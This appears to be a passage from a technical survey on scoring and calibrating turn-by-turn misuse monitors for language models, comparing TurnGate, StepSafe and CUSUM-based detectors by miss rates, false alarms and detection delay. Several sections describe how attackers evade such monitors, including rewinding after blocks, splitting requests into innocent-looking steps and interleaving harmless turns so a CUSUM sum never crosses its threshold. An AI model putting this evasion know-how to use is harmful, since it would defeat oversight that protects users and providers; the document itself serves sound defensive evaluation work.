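| User's messages only, GPT-5.2 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 0.428 |
| Intention analysis, GPT-OSS-120B | 97.7 | 4.5 | 63.8 | 31.7 | 0.574 |
| Trajectory-trained | 39.1 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 0.532 |
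| Turn-trained, equal weights | 7.0 | 73.8 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 0.224 |
| Turn-trained, weighted by reward | 16.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 0.479 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 0.602 |

Linear credit has to be read alongside the first column. The intention-analysis monitor, which asks a model to describe the user's aim and then asks whether that aim is harmful, has the second-highest credit at 0.574, but it blocks almost everyone. Shen and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the credit and the share of harmless conversations left alone. They call this F1 too, but unlike standard F1, it doesn't depend on how common attacks are in the test set. With linear credit, TurnGate scores 0.699 on this measure, the trajectory-trained monitor 0.568 and the intention-analysis monitor 0.045.

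TurnGate is the reward-weighted monitor in the row above it with an added round of reinforcement learning, which cuts misses by 20.2 percentage points. Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate timing, but blocks on the exact turn rose by 7.1 points and early blocks by 13.1, so TurnGate blocked nearly two thirds of the newly caught attacks early. The average distance between the block and the sufficiency turn also grew slightly, from 0.90 to 1.02 turns. The training still helped, because it reduced misses while barely changing the share of harmless conversations blocked.

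Whether TurnGate or the trajectory-trained monitor scores higher on the attacks depends on how much credit an early block gets. If that credit averages φ, TurnGate scores 0.414 + 0.409φ and the trajectory-trained monitor scores 0.282 + 0.629φ, so they tie when φ is 0.6. Under the linear rule, early blocks got an average of about 0.46 for TurnGate and 0.40 for the trajectory-trained monitor, so TurnGate leads. Giving full credit to any block made in time would put the trajectory-trained monitor ahead, at 0.911 to 0.823.

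TurnGate does much worse on subjects outside its training. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3 percent of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8 percent for a version trained on cybersecurity. When the cybersecurity version was tested on chemistry, misses rose from 11.8 to 41.2 percent, and the share of harmless conversations blocked rose from 2.6 to 26.1 percent. Misses more than doubled in both tests, though Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate.

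### A persistent attacker

The objective assumes that a block ends the attack. Shen and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using a live attacker that responds to a block by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another line of questioning. They varied how many rounds of attempts the attacker could make.

With one round, the attacker got past TurnGate for 26 percent of its aims. With five rounds, it succeeded for just under 68 percent against TurnGate and about 77 percent against the intention-analysis method, while Qwen3Guard was little better than no defence. TurnGate was the best monitor at every number of rounds tested.

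If every round had an independent 26 percent chance of success, at least one of five rounds would succeed 78 percent of the time. The real figure was lower, most likely because some aims are harder than others and attempts at them keep failing.

A replay score can't include this effect, and the right penalty for a missed attack depends on it. When an attacker can rewind freely, a timely block only delays the attack. A provider that suspends the account after the first or second block gets much closer to the protection that the replay figures imply. An early block on an attacker is then worth more than the credit rules allow, because it uses up one of the attacker's chances before any harm is done.

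### StepSafe's rewards for continuing, asking and stopping

The monitor that Gu and colleagues train, also called StepSafe, can pass a step, block it or ask a clarifying question. The reward for each choice depends on where the step falls relative to the first visible signal (turn 3 of the ten-turn attack), the policy boundary (turn 4) and the last preventable step (turn 7).

| Stage | Turns in the ten-turn attack | Continue | Ask | Stop |
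|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or any step of a safe run | 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | 3 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary | 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary | 5 and 6 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking is the best choice while the agent's purpose is still unclear, but it becomes less useful as harm approaches. If the boundary is the last preventable step, the bottom row applies. Training leaves out all later steps, so the schedule has no separate penalty for a late flag.

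Gu and colleagues don't add up the rewards over a run, but they can be summed by counting each monitor's flag as a stop and every earlier turn as a decision to continue. Monitor W totals 0, monitor X 1, monitor Y −1 and monitor Z −3. Monitor X comes first because monitor Y loses a point on each of the four turns it lets pass from turn 3 to turn 6. ERDE, linear credit and this total each put a different monitor first on the same attack. A monitor that asked a question at turn 3 would total 3, more than any of the four.

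In training, the monitor produces several responses to the same history, and each response is scored by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own. Suppose one response at turn 3 asks, one stops and two continue, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −1. Asking scores 1 − (0.5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1.5, stopping scores 0.83, and continuing scores −1.17. Training therefore pushes the monitor towards asking, less strongly towards stopping, and away from continuing. The calculation doesn't include later turns, so a correct decision at turn 1 isn't penalised for a miss at turn 7.

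The schedule gives a needless stop and a missed step the same one-point penalty, but the training method weights them differently. Most steps in most runs are safe, so Gu and colleagues give safe steps half of the total weight and intervention steps the other half. An error on an intervention step, the rarer kind, therefore counts for more. The weight of a miss depends on the proportion of each kind of step in the training data, not on an estimate of how much damage a miss does.

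The next table shows results on 4,033 runs from five public benchmarks. A miss means no intervention by the last preventable step.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
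| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

The smaller StepSafe beats StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor by the paper's combined score, on both counts. The larger StepSafe misses about as many unsafe runs as Claude Sonnet 5 but flags more than twice as many safe ones. StepSafe had an advantage over the other open monitors because it was trained on step labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, which also labelled the test's landmarks.

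One effect of the staged rewards is that the monitor flags runs more readily. Ordinary supervised training produced a monitor that missed 35.4 percent of unsafe runs and flagged 18.2 percent of safe ones. Adding the staged rewards reduced the missed unsafe runs to 27.2 percent but raised the flagged safe runs to 20.9 percent. Gu and colleagues also tested 327 pairs of runs on the same task, one safe and one unsafe. The staged rewards lowered the share of pairs the monitor got entirely right from 70.9 to 68.2 percent, because it more often flagged both runs in a pair.

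A further stage of training fixed this. The monitor writes rules explaining its recurring false alarms, and training keeps a rule only if it would clear at least half of those false alarms and none of the similar real violations it is checked against. The kept rules then guide the monitor's reasoning on safe steps. The share of pairs the monitor got right rose to 75.5 percent, while misses were almost unchanged at 27.6 percent.

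Gu and colleagues emphasise that the larger StepSafe intervened exactly at the last preventable step in 29.3 percent of 1,260 unsafe runs, more than any other open monitor. But the reward schedule favours stopping at the boundary. It gives the same reward for stopping at the boundary as at the last preventable step, and subtracts a point for every step in between that the monitor lets pass. The two goals agree only when the boundary is also the last preventable step.

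### A break-even calculation

A deployer choosing between two monitors doesn't need to give each kind of error an exact weight. It is enough to know the ratio of weights at which the choice changes. TurnGate misses 17.7 percent of attacks and blocks 16.6 percent of harmless conversations. The trajectory-trained monitor misses fewer attacks (8.9 percent) but blocks more harmless conversations (39.1 percent).

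Let π be the share of conversations that are attacks, m the share of attacks missed and f the share of harmless conversations blocked. Leaving out the cost of early blocks, the average cost per conversation is

π × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × f × (cost of a false block).

Suppose 1 percent of conversations are attacks. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are attacks and 99,000 are harmless.

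| | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-trained monitor | 89 | 38,709 |
| TurnGate | 177 | 16,434 |
| Difference | 88 | 22,275 |

The trajectory-trained monitor stops 88 more attacks and blocks 22,275 more harmless conversations. It is the better choice only if one missed attack does more harm than about 253 false blocks (22,275 / 88).

Two other options are using no monitor and blocking everyone, which amounts to closing the service. The table shows, for each option, how many false blocks a miss must outweigh for that option to be better than the one before it.

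| Share of attacks | TurnGate beats no monitor | Trajectory-trained beats TurnGate | Blocking everyone beats trajectory-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 23 | 62 |
| 1% | 20 | 253 | 677 |
| 0.1% | 201 | 2,554 | 6,836 |

At 1 percent, the trajectory-trained monitor is the best option only if one miss counts as much as 253 to 677 false blocks. If a miss counts for less than 20 false blocks, no monitor is worth using. The other 15 monitors in the comparison are never the best option at any weighting, at least with the settings that Shen and colleagues tested.

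The first row shows how misleading a balanced test set can be. Half of the test conversations are attacks, so the trajectory-trained monitor is the better choice even if a miss is only as bad as three false blocks. Most people would consider a successful attack worse than that. In traffic where attacks are rare, a miss would have to be much worse relative to a false block before the trajectory-trained monitor became the better choice.

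Penalizing early blocks makes little difference when attacks are rare. The trajectory-trained monitor blocks 62.9 percent of attacks early, and TurnGate blocks 40.9 percent early. If an early block carries the same penalty as a false block, the break-even ratio rises only from 253 to 256 at an attack rate of 1 percent. On a balanced test set, it nearly doubles, from 2.6 to 5.1. TurnGate's objective differs from an ordinary count of misses and false alarms because it also penalizes early blocks, but this penalty matters mostly on balanced test sets.

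The false-block rates matter far more, and they come from conversations chosen to resemble attacks. If only 5 percent of a service's harmless traffic resembles attacks, and neither monitor blocks any of the rest, the difference in false blocks shrinks to a twentieth and the break-even ratio at 1 percent falls from 253 to about 13. If instead the true difference between the monitors' miss rates were 4.4 points rather than 8.8, the ratio would double from 253 to about 506.

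### Who sets the weights

So far, the people who design the test or train the monitor have mostly set the weights. The eRisk 2017 rule for false alarms made one missed user count as much as 7.7 false alarms. If the gambling task used the same rule, as its scores suggest, one missed gambler counted as much as about 26. The difference comes only from how many at-risk users the organisers put in each test set, not from any judgment that missing a gambler is worse than missing someone with depression.

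A deployer knows more about its own traffic and about how a false block affects its users. A blocked student can ask again somewhere else, while an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's data may leave a mess. But the deployer isn't neutral either, because it loses customers when it blocks too much, whereas the victims of a missed attack are often people who have never used the service. A company that counts only its own losses will give missed attacks too little weight. Regulators or insurers could correct for this if they had the figures.

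Some missed attacks also do more harm than others. TurnGate's test set covers both phishing and explosives, and its results count a missed phishing page the same as missed instructions for an explosive. Separate miss rates for each kind of harm would let a deployer give each its own weight.

A single cost-weighted score is of little use to anyone who disagrees with its weights. It is more useful to report the percentages of attacks missed, blocked early and blocked on time, and the percentage of harmless conversations blocked, because readers can then apply their own weights. Shen and colleagues publish all of these percentages, which makes the break-even calculation possible even though their training weights aren't public.

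It also helps to report where the ranking changes. Shen and colleagues give their combined score under all three credit rules, and TurnGate comes first each time. It would also come first if early blocks earned full credit, with 0.83 against 0.73 for the trajectory-trained monitor. The order below it changes with the rule. The monitor that reads only the user's messages beats the trajectory-trained one under exact credit (0.402 to 0.386) but loses to it under linear credit (0.516 to 0.568). TurnGate is therefore the best of these monitors under any reasonable view of early blocks, but anyone making a claim about second or third place would need to name the rule.

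## Trading speed against false alarms

A monitor that flags every conversation at its first turn catches the ten-turn attack six turns before the sufficiency turn, one turn earlier than monitor W. But it also stops every harmless user at the first message, so comparing two monitors' timing is fair only when their false-alarm rates are about equal.

### False alarms per turn and per conversation

The false-positive rate counts whole conversations. Some papers instead report the share of harmless turns that the monitor flags, which is usually a much smaller number, because every turn is another chance to make a mistake. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless turn with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n turns is

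1 − (1 − p)^n.

| False alarms per turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

To flag no more than 10 percent of harmless 20-turn conversations, the monitor can afford errors on only about 0.5 percent of turns.

False alarms are rarely independent. A novelist who asks about poisons may trigger the same monitor many times in one conversation, while most users never trigger it. If the false alarm rate is 1 percent per turn and each conversation has 20 turns, the share of conversations with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1 percent, if every turn is flagged in the affected conversations, to 20 percent, if no conversation has more than one. An evaluator therefore has to measure that share directly.

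*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a stress test of two detection tools on 587 harmless conversations. The first tool looks for the turns responsible for a harmful outcome, and it wrongly picked out 19.8 percent of user turns. The second judges each conversation as a whole, and it wrongly flagged 20.4 percent of conversations. The two rates are not directly comparable. The conversations averaged about six user turns, so if the first tool's errors were independent, it would have picked out at least one turn in about 75 percent of conversations.

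Reducing these repeated errors can mean missing real events. In *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026), a monitor checked 20 links in a network over 151 overlapping windows of data. With a threshold that allowed about 1 percent false alarms per check, it raised an alarm in 90 percent of runs where nothing had changed. A stricter threshold and a rule requiring the signal to persist for longer cut that to 10 percent, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, compared with none at the loosest setting.

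### When attacks are rare

Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate per conversation, precision, the share of alerts that are real, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table shows this share for a monitor with 90 percent recall.

| Share of attacks | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
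|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep the same share of alerts real.

Mistaking a rate per turn for a rate per conversation makes these forecasts far too optimistic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. A provider that reads "1 percent false alarms" as a rate per conversation would expect about one alert in 12 to be real. But if the rate is per turn, and conversations last 20 turns with independent errors, only about one alert in 200 is real.

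False alarms can also slow the response to real attacks. If 100 of 100,000 daily conversations are attacks, a monitor with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate raises 90 real alerts and 999 false ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 91 hours of work. If the reviewers fall behind, an alert raised at turn 5 may not be reviewed until long after the conversation has ended.

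### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A monitor can avoid reacting to every odd message, and still catch an attack with no single alarming turn, by adding up weak evidence. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which comes from industrial quality control. Let x_t be the excess score, meaning the suspicion score at turn t minus a baseline. Starting from S_0 = 0, the monitor calculates

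S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t)

and flags at the first turn where S_t reaches a threshold h.

| Turn | Excess score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The sum passes a threshold of 2 at turn 4 and a threshold of 3 at turn 5. The higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays this flag by one turn. A monitor that compared each turn's excess score with a threshold of 2 would never flag, because the highest excess score is 1.4.

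The reset at zero prevents harmless early turns from masking a later attack. Suppose the user begins with ten harmless turns, each with an excess of −0.5. An ordinary running total would fall to −5, and the four suspicious turns, which add 3.5, would raise it only to −1.5. CUSUM is still at zero when the attack starts, so it flags on the same suspicious request as before.

The choice of baseline matters more in long conversations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses the textbook baseline, which is halfway between the average score on harmless material and the average on harmful material. Harmless turns then push the sum down. *SafeDream* subtracts the harmless average, so harmless turns add zero on average. Since the sum can't go below zero, random variation will tend to push it up as the conversation goes on. This probably matters little in *SafeDream*'s short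 test conversations, but it could cause many false alarms in conversations of a hundred turns.

### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any monitor can detect a change while keeping false alarms rare. The result assumes that scores follow one probability distribution, p_0, before the change and another, p_1, after it. The information in each turn is the average of ln(p_1 / p_0) over turns after the change. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, and measure it in units called nats. If γ is the average number of turns between false alarms, then for large γ the shortest possible delay is about

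ln γ / D.

This is a worst-case delay, taken over every turn at which the change might come.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use CUSUM to detect when a model's reasoning has settled on an answer. Their description of the method shows where the formula comes from. If the excess score is ln(p_1 / p_0), a threshold of h keeps false alarms at least e^h turns apart on average, so setting h to ln γ meets the target of γ turns. After the change, each turn adds D to the sum on average, so it takes about ln γ / D turns to reach the threshold.

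| Turns between false alarms | D = 0.5 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 turns | 4.6 turns | 2.3 turns |
| 1,000 | 13.8 turns | 6.9 turns | 3.5 turns |
| 10,000 | 18.4 turns | 9.2 turns | 4.6 turns |

The delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them ten times rarer adds a fixed number of turns, about 2.3 if each turn carries one nat of information. Doubling the information per turn halves the delay.

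In the ten-turn attack, the sufficiency turn comes three turns after the first harmful commitment. For a delay of three turns with 1,000 turns between false alarms, the formula requires 2.3 nats per turn, which means the evidence in a typical turn would have to be about ten times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation. An attacker who splits a request into innocent-looking steps is trying to keep that ratio close to one.

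### How well the bound fits conversations

Most conversations are too short for the formula to be accurate, since it describes long streams with false alarms far apart. Some of the delays in the table are longer than the six turns left after turn 4 of the ten-turn attack. If the predicted delay is nine turns, the monitor will usually miss that attack. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (Roda-Salichs, Gasbarri and colleagues, 2025) notes that later proofs extended CUSUM's optimality to finite times. But that optimality concerns the average time between false alarms, while a provider usually wants to limit the share of harmless users it interrupts.

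The basic theory also treats turns as independent, although each message in a conversation responds to the last. Roda-Salichs and colleagues describe an extension to dependent data, and Xu and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM-type detectors still work under mild dependence. If a stateful monitor scores the whole conversation at every turn, a suspicious message at turn 3 also raises the scores at turns 4 and 5, and adding up those scores counts the same evidence three times. CUSUM works better when each score covers only the new evidence in that turn.

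Attacks that escalate fit the assumption of a sudden change poorly. Their early turns carry the least information, so a bound based on the average harmful turn overstates how well a monitor can catch them at the start. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor that raised no flag during most successful jailbreaks. They attribute this to attackers spreading the harm across turns that each look harmless.

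Finally, the theory assumes that the harmful distribution stays fixed, but a user can change tactics after a refusal. Provost (2001) similarly notes in the talk *Activity Monitoring* that fraud changes in response to detection methods. Suppose the user in the CUSUM example inserts a harmless request, with an excess of −0.5, before each suspicious one after the first. The scores become −0.5, 0.2, −0.5, 0.8, −0.5, 1.1, −0.5 and 1.4, and the sum passes 2 only at turn 8, after the user has made all four suspicious requests instead of three. With a threshold of 3, the monitor never flags.

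### A bound compared with real detectors

Itkin measured how close real detectors come to the bound when a language model starts to hallucinate, or make claims its source doesn't support. The test set has 2,700 model-written answers, and human annotators marked hallucinations in 943 of them. The detectors read 33 measurements for each token, and Itkin set their thresholds so that false alarms came 100 tokens apart on average. The measurements carry an estimated 3.5 nats per token, which gives a bound of ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

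| Detector | Mean delay on the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector's delay was about nine times the bound. It also caught the fewest onsets, so part of its speed may come from catching only the easier ones. Counting each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer raised the average delays to between 56 and 66 tokens.

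Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores. After the recurrent network reduces the 33 measurements to a single score, only 0.78 nats per token are still usable, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The actual delay was about twice that, and the theory doesn't explain the difference well. A standard correction for correlated tokens predicted a delay of 126 tokens, about 11 times the actual one. Better scoring also helped more than adding up evidence. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5.

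The false-alarm limit was looser than it sounds. Answers average about 120 tokens, so if errors were independent, about 70 percent of clean answers would contain a false alarm. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1 percent of clean answers would require an error rate of about one token in 10,000. The loose limit may help explain the low recall, because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. When Itkin allowed half as many false alarms, the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 32 percent of onsets instead of 24 percent.

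The delays don't transfer to misuse because they are measured in tokens, on one dataset, and hallucinations don't change in response to the detector. The evidence also arrives in a different order. Itkin cites earlier work that found the first token of a hallucination much easier to detect than later ones, whereas the first steps of a decomposition attack are often the most innocent. Adding up evidence may therefore help more against misuse than it did against hallucinations. An evaluator could still use the same procedure, estimating the information per turn and comparing real delays with the bound, but the estimate would hold only for attacks like those in the test set.

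### Curves of delay against false alarms

Each threshold gives one delay and one false-alarm rate, so varying the threshold produces a curve. This curve is called the activity monitoring operating characteristic, or AMOC, after the name Fawcett and Provost (1999) gave this kind of problem in *Activity Monitoring*. *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) describes the AMOC curve as a plot of the expected time to detection against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. A lower curve is better, since the ideal monitor has no delay and no false alarms.

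A missed attack has no detection delay, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring it. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021), which covers disease outbreaks, counts a miss as a delay equal to the length of the outbreak. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) plots missed alarms on a separate graph and also compares methods at the threshold where each misses 5 percent of faults. Separating misses from delay shows whether a poor result comes from slow detection or from misses.

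Two monitors' curves can cross, as they do for the invented monitors J and K below. Their delays are measured in turns and include a penalty for misses.

| False-positive rate | Monitor J | Monitor K |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Monitor K has the shorter delay when averaged over the whole range of false-alarm rates, but a provider that can tolerate a rate of only 1 percent should choose monitor J. For this reason, *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* measures the area under the curve only where the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent. A similar curve would help compare *SafeDream* and TARS, whose false-alarm rates differed.

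An alternative is to plot the share of events detected in time. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) counts an event as detected if an alarm comes within W time steps of its onset, and plots this share against the false-alarm rate per step. It also gives the score for random alarms. If a monitor flags each step with probability α, it detects

1 − (1 − α)^W

of events. With a 10 percent chance per step and a window of four steps, the same length as StepShield's default, random alarms detect 34 percent of events. If only the first flag counts and the onset is at turn 4, the monitor must also stay silent for three turns, and the share falls to 25 percent. A timely share of 25 percent at that false-alarm rate would therefore be no evidence of skill.

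For harm monitors, the most useful version of the plot puts the false-positive rate per conversation on the horizontal axis and the timely share on the vertical axis. A second line for early flags on attacks would let readers decide whether to count those as successes.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

A deployer must choose a threshold before seeing the results, but the best point on a curve drawn from test data is picked afterward, so its score benefits from chance. Interval credit on decomposition attacks fell by about 0.12 when Pramod and colleagues set thresholds from separate harmless trajectories.

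The separate set must also be large enough. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is 10 percent, the rate measured on 58 harmless conversations has a standard error of about four percentage points. Measuring lower rates takes much more data. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations could have a true rate of up to about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* sets its threshold with a method that allows for the size of the calibration set. Suppose a threshold flags k of n harmless calibration conversations. The method chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

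(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 99 harmless conversations and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. With a limit of 1 percent, it may flag none, and with fewer than 99 conversations no threshold qualifies. The limit then holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version makes it hold for nearly all of them, but with a less sensitive threshold.

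The paper compared this method with monitors based on sequential hypothesis tests, using conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. All the monitors kept false alarms within the limit. One of the sequential tests caught the most unsafe conversations. The simple thresholds flagged earlier, but the delays were measured only on the conversations each monitor caught.

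These guarantees assume that future conversations resemble the calibration set, and a monitor can behave very differently on new data. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of about 1.0 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on a test set with human-written attacks. A deployer can at least check the false-positive rate by running the monitor on a sample of its own harmless traffic before the monitor is allowed to block anyone, and again whenever the model or its users change.
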